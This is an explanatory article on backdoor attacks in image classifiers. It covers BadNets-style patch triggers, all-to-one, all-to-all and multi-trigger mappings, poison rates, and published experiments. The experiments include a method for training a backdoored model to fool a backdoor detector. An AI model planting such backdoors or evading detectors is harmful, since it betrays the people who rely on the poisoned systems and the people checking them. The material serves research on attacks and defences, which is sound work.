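# Patch backdoors in image classifiers with several triggers or several target classes

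## What changes when a patch backdoor has more than one trigger or target?

A backdoor in an image classifier is a hidden rule that an attacker plants during training. The classifier labels ordinary images as its owner expects, but it gives an answer the attacker chose in advance when an image contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. In a patch backdoor, the trigger is a small visible pattern that covers part of the image, such as a white square in a corner. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the attack. In its best-known example, a classifier labels a stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it as a speed-limit sign.

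Most later work uses one patch and one target class, but the method doesn't require this. One patch can make the classifier mislabel images from each class as a different wrong class, and one model can respond to several patches, each with its own target class. These arrangements give the attacker different kinds of control and require the classifier to learn different tasks.

### The classifier, the patch and the poisoned data

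An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image, computes a probability for each class, and picks the class with the highest probability. It computes these probabilities through a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds an offset and applies a simple non-linear function. The results, called activations, become the next layer's inputs. In a convolutional network, the usual design for images, the early layers slide small filters over the image, so each of their activations depends only on a small region.

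For each class, the output layer computes a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations, and the softmax function turns these sums into probabilities. The output layer receives no other information about the image, so a patch can change the classifier's answer only by changing those activations.

During training, an algorithm works through a large set of labelled images and adjusts the classifier's weights to reduce the loss, which measures how far the classifier's outputs are from the labels. The algorithm treats every label as correct. In data poisoning, an attacker exploits this by adding altered examples to the training set. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) distinguishes backdoors from other kinds of poisoning because a backdoor attacker also needs some access to the images that the finished model receives, to add the trigger.

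Stamping a patch on an image x follows one formula:

`T(x) = (1 - m) * x + m * p`

Here p holds the pixels of the patch, and m is the mask, a grid the size of the image with 1s where the patch goes and 0s elsewhere. The sign * means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The first term blanks out the area under the patch, and the second fills it in. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, stamp a white square of 3 by 3 pixels on images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, so this mask has 9 ones and 1,015 zeros. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, use the same formula with what they call a blending mask. A mask value of 0.3, for instance, would mix 30 per cent patch with 70 per cent original pixel.

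The attacker plants the backdoor by stamping a trigger patch on some training images and giving them the labels that the backdoor should produce. The other images keep their true labels. A classifier trained on this mixture learns both its ordinary task and the backdoor.

Clean accuracy is the share of unstamped test images that the model classifies correctly. An attacker wants it to stay normal, since a drop would reveal the tampering. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of stamped test images that receive the attacker's intended label. With several targets, the intended label can differ between images, so a stamped image classified as the wrong target counts as a failure. Images that already belong to the target class are best left out of the ASR, because the model would label them that way without a backdoor.

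The third figure is the poison rate, which *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* (2024) defines as the number of poisoned samples divided by the size of the dataset. A poisoned sample is a training image that carries a trigger and a false label. The rate depends slightly on how the attacker adds these images. Some attackers replace clean images with stamped ones, but Gu and colleagues kept the originals and added stamped copies, so copies equal to 10 per cent of the original set make up about 9 per cent of the enlarged one.

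The poison rate becomes more ambiguous when a backdoor has several triggers or targets. Poisoning 2 per cent of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images gives an attacker 1,000 poisoned images. With one trigger and one target, all 1,000 train the model to link that trigger to that target. If four triggers share them equally, each gets 250 images, or 0.5 per cent of the training set. If one trigger has to map each of the ten classes to a different target, each class gets 100 images. A poison rate for these attacks means little unless the paper says whether it is the total or the share per trigger.

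### One function for every form

A single function G describes all the forms. It takes the trigger k on the image and the image's true class y, and returns the class G(k, y) that the attacker wants. An image without a trigger should get its true class y.

An all-to-one attack uses one trigger, and G returns the same class t for every image. An all-to-all attack also uses one trigger, but the result depends on the image's true class y. The usual rule is G(y) = (y + 1) mod K, where K is the number of classes, so class 0 becomes class 1 and the last class becomes class 0. Gu and colleagues first tried this rule on handwritten digits.

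With one trigger per target, trigger k sends every image to class t_k, regardless of the image's true class. Several triggers can also share one target, so that G returns t for each of them. Veldanda, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *NNoculation*, describe a trigger combination attack, in which the backdoor responds only when two patches appear together, in their case a red square and a yellow triangle. G must then take the whole set of patches on the image as input, and it returns the true class unless both are present.

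The table applies these rules to a classifier with four traffic-sign classes, in the order Stop, Speed limit, No entry, Keep right. The attacker has a yellow sticker and a flower sticker. Each cell gives the class that the attacker wants the classifier to predict for a sign of that column's class.

| Form | Patch on the sign | Stop | Speed limit | No entry | Keep right | What the attacker decides at test time |
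|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-one | yellow | Speed limit | Speed limit | Speed limit | Speed limit | whether to stamp |
| All-to-all | yellow | Speed limit | No entry | Keep right | Stop | whether to stamp |
| One trigger per target | yellow | Speed limit | Speed limit | Speed limit | Speed limit | which target to produce |
| | flower | Keep right | Keep right | Keep right | Keep right | |
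| Several triggers, one target | yellow or flower | Speed limit | Speed limit | Speed limit | Speed limit | whether to stamp, and with which patch |
| Patches that work only together | yellow alone or flower alone | Stop | Speed limit | No entry | Keep right | whether to complete the pair |
| | yellow and flower | Speed limit | Speed limit | Speed limit | Speed limit | |

An all-to-all backdoor gives the attacker no choice of target at test time, because the patch can push a given image to only one predefined class, as Doan, Lao and Li (2022) point out in *Marksman Backdoor*. The yellow sticker can make the classifier label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, but getting a keep-right label instead would have required a different mapping before training. With one trigger per target, the attacker can choose the target at test time by choosing the sticker.

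Four classes allow 12 pairs of a source class and a different target class. The all-to-all rule uses 4 of these pairs, while four patches, one for each target, cover all 12. On the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a common test set with 43 classes, the all-to-all rule uses 43 pairs, while one patch for each target covers all 1,806.

Hou, Hua and colleagues (2022), in *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm*, describe a case where that freedom matters. A company uses face recognition to control its office doors, and each manager has a private room. An intruder who wants to enter several rooms has to pass for several managers in turn. An all-to-all backdoor would let the intruder pass for only one person, the one whose class follows the intruder's in the list.

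With one trigger per target, the classifier has to tell the patches apart but can ignore the rest of the picture. In an all-to-all attack, it has to detect the patch and still recognise the sign.

Using several triggers for one target gives the attacker redundancy but no new outcomes. If a defender finds and disables the yellow sticker, the flower still works. A combination trigger helps hide the backdoor because neither patch activates it alone. To train one, the attacker needs images with both patches and the false label, plus extra images with a single patch and the true label. Without those extra images, the classifier could learn to respond to either patch.

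Between these forms lie many mixtures. Wang and colleagues study All-to-X attacks, in which one trigger divides the source classes into X groups and sends each group to its own target. All-to-one is the case X = 1, and all-to-all is the case where X equals the number of classes. Hou and colleagues combine the two kinds of multiplicity: N target classes, each with M triggers of its own, any one of which is enough. (Their triggers are faint images hidden in the picture and not patches, but the mapping is the same.)

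A trigger can also be designed to work only on images from one source class. In TrojAI, a US research programme on backdoor detection, some models had up to four triggers, each with its own source class and target class. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) specifies that such a trigger should have no effect on images outside its source class. For these backdoors, G depends on both of its inputs, because the patch determines the source and target classes and the image must belong to that source class.

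### Why one trigger cannot give a class two targets

Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *UMD*, define the whole family of single-trigger attacks under the name X2X, because their detector has to work without knowing which classes the attacker paired. An X2X attack consists of a way of embedding the trigger and a set of pairs (s, t) of source and target classes. The two classes in a pair must differ, and no source class can appear in more than one pair.

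The second condition follows because a classifier gives only one answer per image. Suppose the attacker puts the yellow sticker on many stop signs, then labels half of them Speed limit and the other half Keep right. Nothing in a stamped picture shows which of the two labels it should get. At test time, the shares of stamped stop signs classified as Speed limit and as Keep right add up to at most 100 per cent, so if one success rate is 90 per cent, the other cannot exceed 10 per cent.

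Xiang and colleagues make the same point using the loss. If the loss is 0 for the wanted answer and 1 for any other, a perfect attack needs an average loss of 0 on both pairs. But on the same stamped images the two averages always sum to at least 1, so no amount of training can bring both to 0.

Gu and colleagues use this conflict in what they call a random target attack, in which the attacker gives stamped traffic signs randomly chosen wrong labels. The attacker aims only to make the classifier wrong and gives up control over which class it predicts.

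With a second trigger, a backdoor can map one class to two targets. The yellow sticker can map Stop to Speed limit and the flower can map Stop to Keep right, because the two stamped images differ. TrojAI used such one-to-two mappings and required distinct triggers for them. In the notation above, G returns one value for each combination of trigger and class, so two targets for one class require two values of k.

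The condition allows any number of source classes to share a target. Even with one trigger, the attacker can choose among many mappings. Each of the K classes can keep its own label or be mapped to one of the K − 1 others, which gives K^K − 1 mappings after excluding the one that changes nothing. That is 255 mappings for the four traffic signs and almost ten billion for the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

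### The same names for different attacks

Authors use "multi-target" in two incompatible senses. Nguyen and Tran (2020) apply it to all-to-all attacks, as do Nguyen and Tran (2021) in *WaNet*, an attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the whole image. They count all the target classes in the model. Hou and colleagues count only the targets that an attacker can reach from one image by changing the trigger, so they classify all-to-all attacks, including WaNet, as single-target. A claim that a defence handles "multi-target attacks" may therefore refer to either kind, and readers can tell which only from the description of the mapping.

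The term "single target" is also ambiguous. Gu and colleagues use it for an attack on one class pair, in which the model classifies digit i as digit j. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* uses it for an all-to-one attack, in which inputs from every class are sent to the same target class.

"Multi-trigger" also has more than one meaning. *Combinatorial Lock for Trojan-Resilient AI Engines via Hash-Assisted Spectral Filtering* (2026) uses it for an attack with several triggers, each of which leads to the same target on its own. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) uses it for an attack that requires two accessories, such as a hat and a bow tie, on the same face.

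The names with letters can also mislead. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses N-to-N for several triggers that each activate their own target. Xiang and colleagues regard this as several all-to-one attacks in the same model, and warn that it is not a case of their X2X, which has one trigger throughout. Hou and colleagues note that the attack first published as N-to-One works only when all its triggers are present, although a reader might take the name to mean several interchangeable triggers with one target.

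### Who trains the model

The attacks also differ in how much power they assume the attacker has. The weaker attacker only supplies data. In *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific, and Compatible Triggers* (2023), this attacker can change the training set and the test image but has no access to the training stage. Hou and colleagues also assume that the attacker does not know the network's structure, loss function or optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights). Because the victim trains the model, the victim has the poisoned images, so a defender can look for them.

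The stronger attacker trains the model. In the outsourcing scenario described by Gu and colleagues, a user sends a network design and a training set to an outside firm and gets trained weights back. The user tests the model on held-out images and accepts it if its accuracy reaches a set level. The firm may poison the data, change the training settings or write the weights by hand, as long as the model passes this test. A user who downloads a ready-made model and adapts it to a new task runs a similar risk. Both attacks by Nguyen and Tran assume total control of training, and Doan and colleagues train a trigger generator together with the classifier. The victim never receives the poisoned training set. In Veldanda and colleagues' version, the defender starts with the model and a small set of clean images, which rules out any defence that filters training data.

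Both attackers can use every form in the table, because each requires only a choice of patches and labels. Xiang and colleagues stress this for X2X attacks, which need no access to the training process. The stronger attacker can still make a difficult mapping easier to learn. Gu and colleagues allowed themselves to change the step size and batch size when training failed to converge, whereas a data supplier depends on the victim's settings. The two-accessory attack on face recognition fixes every training batch at 12 clean images, 10 with both accessories and 10 with only one. A data supplier could match those proportions across the whole dataset, but not in each batch.

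## How can one patch shift every class to another?

In an all-to-all attack, the classifier has to detect the patch, recognise the object, and then output a different class from the one it recognised. In an all-to-one attack, it only has to detect the patch and output the target class, and can ignore the rest of the image.

The extra work is visible during training. Wang and colleagues compared the loss on clean and poisoned CIFAR-10 images over the early passes through the training set (epochs). With one target class, the loss on the poisoned images dropped fast, but with ten it was higher than the loss on the clean images. A network can learn to link a white square to a single label before it can distinguish cats from dogs, but it has to tell them apart before it can learn to turn cats into deer and dogs into frogs.

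### Two networks and a patch detector

An attacker who could redesign the classifier could easily make one patch shift every class to another. Gu and colleagues imagine two copies of a digit classifier running side by side. The first has the normal output labels, and the second has shifted labels, so that it outputs 4 for an image of a 3. A third network checks for the patch. If it detects one, the system uses the second copy's output, and otherwise the first copy's.

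The user normally fixes the network's design, however, so the attacker can change only the weights and can't add a second copy or a detector. Gu and colleagues therefore asked whether one ordinary network can do the work of all three.

The simplest mechanism, in which the patch adds a fixed amount to each class's score whatever the image shows, can't shift every class to another. It is enough for an all-to-one backdoor, because a large addition to the target's score makes the target win on every image. But in the earlier table's traffic sign example, the yellow sticker turns each of the four signs into the next and Keep right back into Stop. A clean stop sign must score higher as Stop than as Speed limit, and a stamped one must score higher as Speed limit, so the sticker has to add more to Speed limit than to Stop. Likewise, it has to add more to No entry than to Speed limit, more to Keep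 right than to No entry, and more to Stop than to Keep right. These four conditions form a circle, so they can't all hold. The same problem arises for any mapping that moves every class, because following the mapping from class to class eventually leads back to a class already passed.

So the patch's effect has to depend on the content of the image. A hidden layer can create this dependence with a gate. The example below uses invented numbers, and trained networks may not be arranged this way.

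Suppose the earlier layers produce a number c for each class, close to 1 if the image looks like that class, and a number d that is 1 if the sticker is present and 0 if not. The next layer has two units for each class i:

`normal_i = max(0, c_i - d)`

`shifted_i = max(0, c_i + d - 1)`

The function max(0, z), which replaces negative values with zero, is a common non-linear function in image classifiers. Without the sticker, the normal units copy the values of c and the shifted units stay at zero. With the sticker, the normal units drop to zero and the shifted units copy c. The output layer connects each normal unit to its own class and each shifted unit to the next class:

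`score_j = normal_j + shifted_(j-1)`

For a stop sign that looks slightly like a speed-limit sign, the numbers are:

| | Stop | Speed limit | No entry | Keep right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class values c | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Scores without the sticker (d = 0) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Scores with the sticker (d = 1) | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |

This network recognises the sign only once and needs eight units for the gate, far fewer than a second copy of the classifier would need. It also shifts its incorrect predictions. If it misclassifies a blurred stop sign as a speed-limit sign, it labels the stamped version No entry, and the attack fails.

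### The experiment on handwritten digits

Gu and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. Their classifier is a plain convolutional network. The first layer slides 16 filters of 5 by 5 pixels over the image, and the second applies 32 filters to the results. After each of these layers, a pooling step averages blocks of 2 by 2 values. The network ends with a layer of 512 units and an output layer for the ten digits. Trained on clean data, it classifies 99.5 per cent of test digits correctly.

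They tried two triggers in the bottom right corner, a single bright pixel and a small pattern of bright pixels. That corner is always dark in the original images, so a clean digit can't activate the backdoor. They then stamped a trigger on copies of randomly chosen training images, changed each label from i to i + 1 (with 9 becoming 0), added the copies to the training set, and retrained the network without altering its design.

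The table gives the percentage of errors for each digit. For stamped images, any answer other than the shifted label counts as an error.

| Digit | Intended label when stamped | Backdoored network, stamped images | Backdoored network, clean images | Clean network, clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
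| 4 | 5 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 7 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| 7 | 8 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 9 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.19 |
| Average | | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

The backdoored network had an error of 0.48 per cent on clean images, against 0.50 per cent for the clean network. That is a difference of about two images in a test set of 10,000, too small to be meaningful. The backdoored network's error on stamped images was 0.56 per cent, which corresponds to an ASR of 99.44 per cent. The digit 9 has the highest error in all three cases, as one would expect if the network recognises stamped digits in much the same way as clean ones.

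Gu and colleagues also used the single-pixel trigger to train 90 networks, each with a backdoor for one pair of digits. The highest error on stamped images in any of them was 0.09 per cent. The all-to-all error is about six times that, though both are tiny on a dataset this easy. Increasing the share of stamped images in the training set lowered the error on stamped digits and raised it on clean ones, and the attack already worked at 10 per cent.

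When Gu and colleagues plotted the first-layer filters of the two all-to-all networks, they found some that appeared to respond specifically to the trigger, like the patch detector in the thought experiment. The filters don't show where the network combines the detector's signal with the digit it has recognised, so they confirm only part of the explanation.

### Random wrong answers on traffic signs

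In the random target attack, each stamped sign gets a randomly chosen wrong label. Gu and colleagues ran it on Faster R-CNN, a network that first locates the signs in a road photograph and then classifies them. The training data came from 8,612 images of US roads, with three classes of sign: stop, speed limit and warning. The trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note.

The backdoored network classified 1.3 per cent of stamped signs correctly, compared with 82.0 per cent for a clean network. Accuracy on clean signs fell from 90.0 to 86.4 per cent. Gu and colleagues call this loss marginal, but it is much larger than any they saw with digits.

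The network must have been using the image content to rule out the true class, because its accuracies on the three classes were 0.8, 0.8 and 1.9 per cent, which add up to only 3.5 per cent. If its output did not depend on the sign, they would add up to 100 per cent, whether it always output "warning" or picked classes at random.

A stamped stop sign has two intended labels here, rather than the one it would have in an all-to-all attack. Training favors neither label, so an attacker who needed a particular one could expect to get it about half the time.

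Gu and colleagues found no first-layer filters dedicated to the patch in the traffic-sign networks. They suggest this is because the signs, and so the stickers, appear at many sizes and angles, so the network would have to build up its detector over several layers. But in the last convolutional layer of the random-target network, they found three groups of units that were active only when the patch was present.

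To test what these units do, they then multiplied the weights leading into them by 20 and retrained the final layers to classify Swedish signs, as a user might do after downloading the model. The change lowered accuracy on stamped Swedish signs from 61.6 to 45.1 per cent, and on clean signs from 74.9 to 68.3 per cent. This is better evidence of what the units do than the appearance of a filter, because changing the units changed the strength of the backdoor.

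### How clean accuracy limits the attack

If a network has to recognise a stamped image before it can shift the label, its ASR should depend on how well it recognises images in general. As a rough model:

`ASR = r * q`

Here r is the share of stamped images whose true class the network still recognises, and q is the share of those images on which it also detects the patch and applies the shift. Under the usual all-to-all rule, a recognition error can't produce the intended label, because no two classes share a target. If the patch hides little of the object, r should be close to the clean accuracy, so even perfect patch detection would give an ASR of only about that level.

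Published results with patches fit this well, with the all-to-all ASR close to the clean accuracy. *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Mu, Niu and colleagues, 2022) reports a clean accuracy of 94.63 per cent and an ASR of 94.41 per cent for an all-to-all model trained on CIFAR-10 with 10 per cent of the training set poisoned in total. With the same patch and a single target, the ASR was 100 per cent, well above the clean accuracy of 94.67 per cent. ASR and clean accuracy were also close in the digit experiment, at 99.44 and 99.52 per cent.

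Two numbers can be close by coincidence, so a better test is to lower one and see whether the other also falls. Nguyen and Tran did this with the input-aware attack, in which a second network generates a different trigger for each image. They blurred the CIFAR-10 test images or reduced their colour depth, which makes the objects harder to recognise. All figures are percentages.

| Change to the test images | All-to-one: clean accuracy | All-to-one: ASR | All-to-all: clean accuracy | All-to-all: ASR |
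|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.65 | 99.32 | 94.49 | 93.16 |
| Light smoothing | 69.30 | 99.61 | 68.37 | 66.63 |
| Stronger smoothing | 35.24 | 99.67 | 34.76 | 35.29 |
| 3-bit colour | 85.81 | 98.76 | 86.56 | 85.38 |
| 1-bit colour | 22.87 | 89.94 | 28.22 | 25.18 |

Under stronger smoothing, the all-to-one model classified only about a third of clean images correctly but still assigned nearly every image with the trigger to the target class. The all-to-all model's ASR fell along with its clean accuracy at each increase in smoothing. These triggers aren't patches, but the contrast is hard to explain unless the all-to-all model depends on recognising the object.

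The type of trigger matters too, because some triggers obscure the object more than others. Mu and colleagues trained all-to-all models with five kinds of trigger on CIFAR-10 at the same 10 per cent total poison rate:

| Trigger | Clean accuracy, all-to-all | ASR, all-to-all | ASR, all-to-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 94.63 | 94.41 | 100.00 |
| Pattern blended over the whole image | 94.89 | 87.94 | 100.00 |
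| Faint wave pattern over the whole image | 94.66 | 84.34 | 98.96 |
| Input-aware trigger | 94.40 | 92.72 | 99.24 |
| Slight warping of the image | 94.49 | 93.47 | 99.50 |

The choice of trigger hardly matters with a single target, but in the all-to-all attack the blended pattern and the wave are much less effective than the patch. Wang and colleagues saw the same difference in attacks with five targets. Three patch triggers reached about 90 per cent, while two triggers that covered the whole image stayed under 80. They explain that a pattern spread over the image interferes with the features that identify the object, whereas a patch leaves most of the image untouched. In the formula, the blended pattern lowers r.

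The warping attack WaNet had its lowest all-to-all ASR, 78.58 per cent, on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, which Nguyen and Tran sorted into eight classes by make-up, smile and open mouth. The model's clean accuracy was only 78.73 per cent, so the attack worked about as well as the classifier did, and the low ASR is not evidence of a weak trigger. The all-to-one version reached 99.33 per cent on the same photographs. On the German traffic signs, which are easier to classify, the all-to-all ASR was 98.31 per cent for warping and 98.13 per cent for the input-aware trigger, just under clean accuracy in each case.

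Clean accuracy isn't a strict upper limit on ASR, though. In *Trojan Horse Training for Breaking Defenses against Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning*, Rajabi, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran (2022) produced a model whose ASR was clearly higher than its clean accuracy. They allow a single trigger to follow any mapping from source classes to target classes, but tested only the next-digit rule on MNIST. Their trigger is a 4-by-4-pixel square at a random position. Ordinary poisoning gave an ASR of 81.06 per cent and a clean accuracy of 91.92 per cent.

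They then used knowledge distillation, in which the backdoored network learns to reproduce the class probabilities that a clean network gives for unstamped images. This raised the ASR to 87.39 per cent and the clean accuracy to 98.74 per cent. Next they trained the network against a detector, a small second network trained to distinguish backdoored models from clean ones by their outputs. They alternated between training the detector to spot the backdoored model and training the model to evade it. At the end the detector performed no better than chance. The ASR had risen to 96.82 per cent, but clean accuracy had dropped to 90.21 per cent.

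This is possible because r refers to stamped images, which a network can recognise better than clean ones after training. A clean network scored 99.3 per cent on the same digits, so an ASR of 96.82 per cent is still below the accuracy achievable on these images. Clean accuracy is a good guide to the maximum ASR when the attacker trains the model in the ordinary way, but not when the training procedure itself lowers accuracy on clean images.

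Rajabi and colleagues' result with ordinary poisoning is also far below the 99.44 per cent that Gu and colleagues reached with the same relabelling rule. A square at a random position can cover part of the digit, and the network has to detect the square wherever it appears. The training settings also differed, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the gap.

### Dividing the poisoned images among the classes

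An all-to-all attack's success rate can approach the model's clean accuracy if enough images are poisoned. The rate is much lower with few poisoned images, because every source class needs its own examples.

Suppose an attacker stamps CIFAR-10 images from every class except horse. The rule would relabel a stamped horse as a ship, but no training image shows a stamped horse with that label. The network can't infer the label from the other nine classes, because ship follows horse only in the dataset's list of classes, and nothing in the pictures reflects that order. In an all-to-one attack, by contrast, a stamped frog labeled "truck" also helps the network classify stamped horses as trucks, since both classes have the same target label.

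An all-to-all attack that poisons 500 images, or 1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training set, has only 50 examples for each class pair. With the 43 classes of German traffic signs, the same number of images would provide 11 or 12 per pair. A second all-to-all trigger in the same model would need its own examples for every pair.

Wang and colleagues measured the effect with their white square on CIFAR-10, where a clean model was 91.7 per cent accurate. At a total poison rate of 0.2 per cent, or 100 images, the all-to-one attack had an ASR of 87.8 per cent, while the all-to-all attack, with only ten images per class pair, reached 43.8 per cent. At 0.5 per cent, or 25 images per pair, the all-to-all attack reached 75.9 per cent. Mu and colleagues used about 500 images per pair to reach 94.41 per cent, though their network was somewhat more accurate.

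Tiny-ImageNet has 100,000 training images in 200 classes. A total poison rate of 0.5 per cent again gives 500 poisoned images, but only two or three for each source class. Wang and colleagues report that the network failed to learn the backdoor at this rate. They tested 20, 100 and 200 target classes on this dataset. With 20 targets, each target still receives about 25 poisoned images, so the problem seems to be too few examples per source class.

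### Choosing an easier mapping

The rule y + 1 is simple, but it relies on the order of classes in a dataset, which has nothing to do with which mappings a network learns easily. Wang and colleagues choose the mapping from the data. They first train their own model, called a surrogate, and average its internal features over all images of each class. The distance between two averages measures how differently the surrogate represents the two classes.

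For attacks with fewer targets than classes, a standard clustering method then groups similar classes. A matching algorithm assigns each group a target so that the total distance between the source classes and their targets is as large as possible. With ten targets on CIFAR-10, one such mapping swaps classes in pairs: aeroplane with dog, car with deer, bird with truck, cat with ship, and frog with horse.

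Grouping helps because the network no longer has to separate classes that look alike. If cats and dogs share a target, a stamped cat that the network mistakes for a dog still gets the intended label. The ASR can therefore exceed the network's accuracy in recognising the exact class. A distant target helps, in their account, because its features overlap less with those of the source class.

On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the new mappings raised the ASR by an average of 25.8 percentage points with 10 targets and 17.5 points with 50. With 100 targets, the full all-to-all case, the gain was only 5.7 points. Each class is then its own group, so only the choice of targets can help. On CIFAR-10 with ten targets, the average gain was 5.8 points. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed within half a point of a clean model's.

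The evidence is stronger for grouping than for distant targets. Wang and colleagues generated 200 random mappings with two targets and found a correlation of 0.51 between the quality of the grouping and the ASR. For all-to-all mappings, the correlation between distance and ASR was 0.42, which they describe as not statistically significant. Choosing targets by distance still beat random choice in their separate test on CIFAR-100.

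An attacker who only supplies data can use this method. When the surrogate's design or optimiser differed from the victim's, the ASR changed by less than 3.3 points. However, the attacker gives up control over the targets, and a mapping chosen for ease of learning may send stop signs to a class that is useless to the attacker. Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could fix the pairs that matter and let the algorithm assign the rest, but they leave studying this to future work.

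## How can several triggers each lead to a different class?

The attacker makes a separate patch for each target class, stamps it on training images from many source classes, and labels those images as the target class. In the traffic-sign example, the trained classifier labels signs with the yellow sticker as Speed limit and signs with the flower as Keep right.

This is easier to learn than an all-to-all shift, because the network only has to detect the patches and tell them apart. A fixed addition to each class's score, which can't produce an all-to-all shift, is enough here:

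`score_j = c_j + B * d_j`

The number c_j, between 0 and 1, measures how much the image looks like class j. The number d_j is the output of a detector for the patch that leads to class j, and B is a weight greater than 1. With B = 2, a stop sign with the flower on it might score 0.9 for Stop and 2 for Keep right, and the same addition would work on any other sign. (These numbers are invented, and a trained network may work differently.)

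The attack becomes unreliable when two patches look alike. Suppose the flower activates its own detector at 0.8 and the yellow sticker's at 0.7. On a no-entry sign, Keep right scores 1.6 and Speed limit scores 1.4, so the attack still works. On a speed-limit sign with c = 0.9, Speed limit scores 2.3, so the classifier outputs Speed limit and the attack fails.

The network doesn't need to recognise the object to choose the target class, so clean accuracy doesn't limit the attack success rate as it does in an ordinary all-to-all attack. The attacker also needs fewer training examples for the same amount of control, because the network learns the same rule from every image with a given trigger, whatever its source class.

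Attackers have made triggers distinguishable in several ways, and only some of these use visible patches:

| What differs between triggers | Visible patch? | Most targets tested in one model |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour of the patch | yes | 8 |
| Strength of one patch | yes | 100 |
| Colour channel | no | 3 |
| Photograph hidden in the image | no | 5 |
| Black-and-white code in the patch | yes | 1,283 |
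| Position, colour channel and stripe direction | no | 100 |

### Patches that look different

Veldanda and colleagues used lipstick, eyebrow highlighter and sunglasses as visible triggers on photographs of 1,283 people. They trained one network in which all three triggers lead to the same person, another in which each leads to a different person, and others with only one trigger.

| Backdoor | Clean accuracy | ASR, lipstick | ASR, eyebrow | ASR, sunglasses |
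|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipstick only | 97.19 | 91.51 | – | – |
| Sunglasses only | 97.89 | – | – | 99.98 |
| Three triggers, one target | 95.84 | 92.2 | 92.2 | 100 |
| Three triggers, three targets | 95.93 | 91.5 | 91.4 | 100 |

The lipstick trigger worked as well alongside two other triggers as it did alone. Giving each trigger its own target lowered the attack success rate by less than a point compared with a shared target, so the network distinguished the triggers well. Clean accuracy was one to two points lower with three triggers than with one.

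Ordinary poisoning did much worse in a test in *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2020). The test increased the number of targets from one to eight on the German traffic signs and on PubFig, a set of photographs of 83 public figures.

| Targets | Traffic signs: ASR | Traffic signs: loss of clean accuracy | PubFig: ASR | PubFig: loss of clean accuracy |
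|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.4 | 0.3 | 98.4 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 96.5 | 0.5 | 87.9 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 67.8 | 1.0 | 76.2 | 4.7 |
| 8 | 52.3 | 2.4 | 57.1 | 5.9 |

Tang and colleagues suggest that the amount of poisoned data may be the cause. For one target, they use stamped images equal to 20 per cent of the original training set. With eight targets at that rate, the stamped images would outnumber the originals. They ran this test as a baseline for their own attack, so it doesn't show the best that ordinary patches can do.

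### One patch at several strengths

In the One-to-N attack, which Xue, He and colleagues published in 2020, all the triggers have the same shape and position. The attacker changes the pixel values in a small, visible square in the bottom right corner, and the amount of change determines the target class.

Each additional target brings the trigger strengths closer together. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so four evenly spaced strengths can be 85 apart, but ten can be only about 28 apart and 43 only about 6. If the attacker adds the trigger to the existing pixel values, the corner's original brightness also makes the strengths harder to tell apart.

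Two groups have rerun the attack to compare it with their own. Hou and colleagues used four target classes, and their subset of ImageNet, a collection of ordinary photographs, had ten classes in total. In *SFIBA*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2025) made every class a target, including all 100 in their ImageNet subset.

| Dataset | Four targets: ASR | Four targets: clean accuracy | Every class: ASR | Every class: clean accuracy |
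|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.61 | 99.26 | not tested | not tested |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.35 | 90.76 | 60.78 | 91.14 |
| German traffic signs | 76.34 | 97.50 | 14.02 | 96.77 |
| ImageNet subset | 88.20 | 98.60 | 11.64 | 82.22 |

Hou and colleagues did not have the original code and warn that their settings may differ from the original ones. Both groups also had an interest in outperforming the older attack, so the exact figures deserve caution. Still, the pattern is the one we would expect if the network confuses neighbouring strengths. The attack worked almost perfectly with four targets on MNIST, where the corner is always dark, but MNIST is also the easiest of the datasets.

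### One trigger per colour channel

A colour image consists of three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks*, which shares its first author with *One-to-N*, hides a short piece of binary text in one channel, and the choice of channel determines the target class.

To hide the text, the attack divides the channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and uses the discrete cosine transform, as JPEG compression does, to rewrite each block as a sum of wave patterns. It stores the text's bits in blocks where the waves are weak, then converts the result back into pixels. The change is invisible and spread over the image, so it isn't a patch. A network can still tell the channels apart because its first-layer filters have separate weights for each colour.

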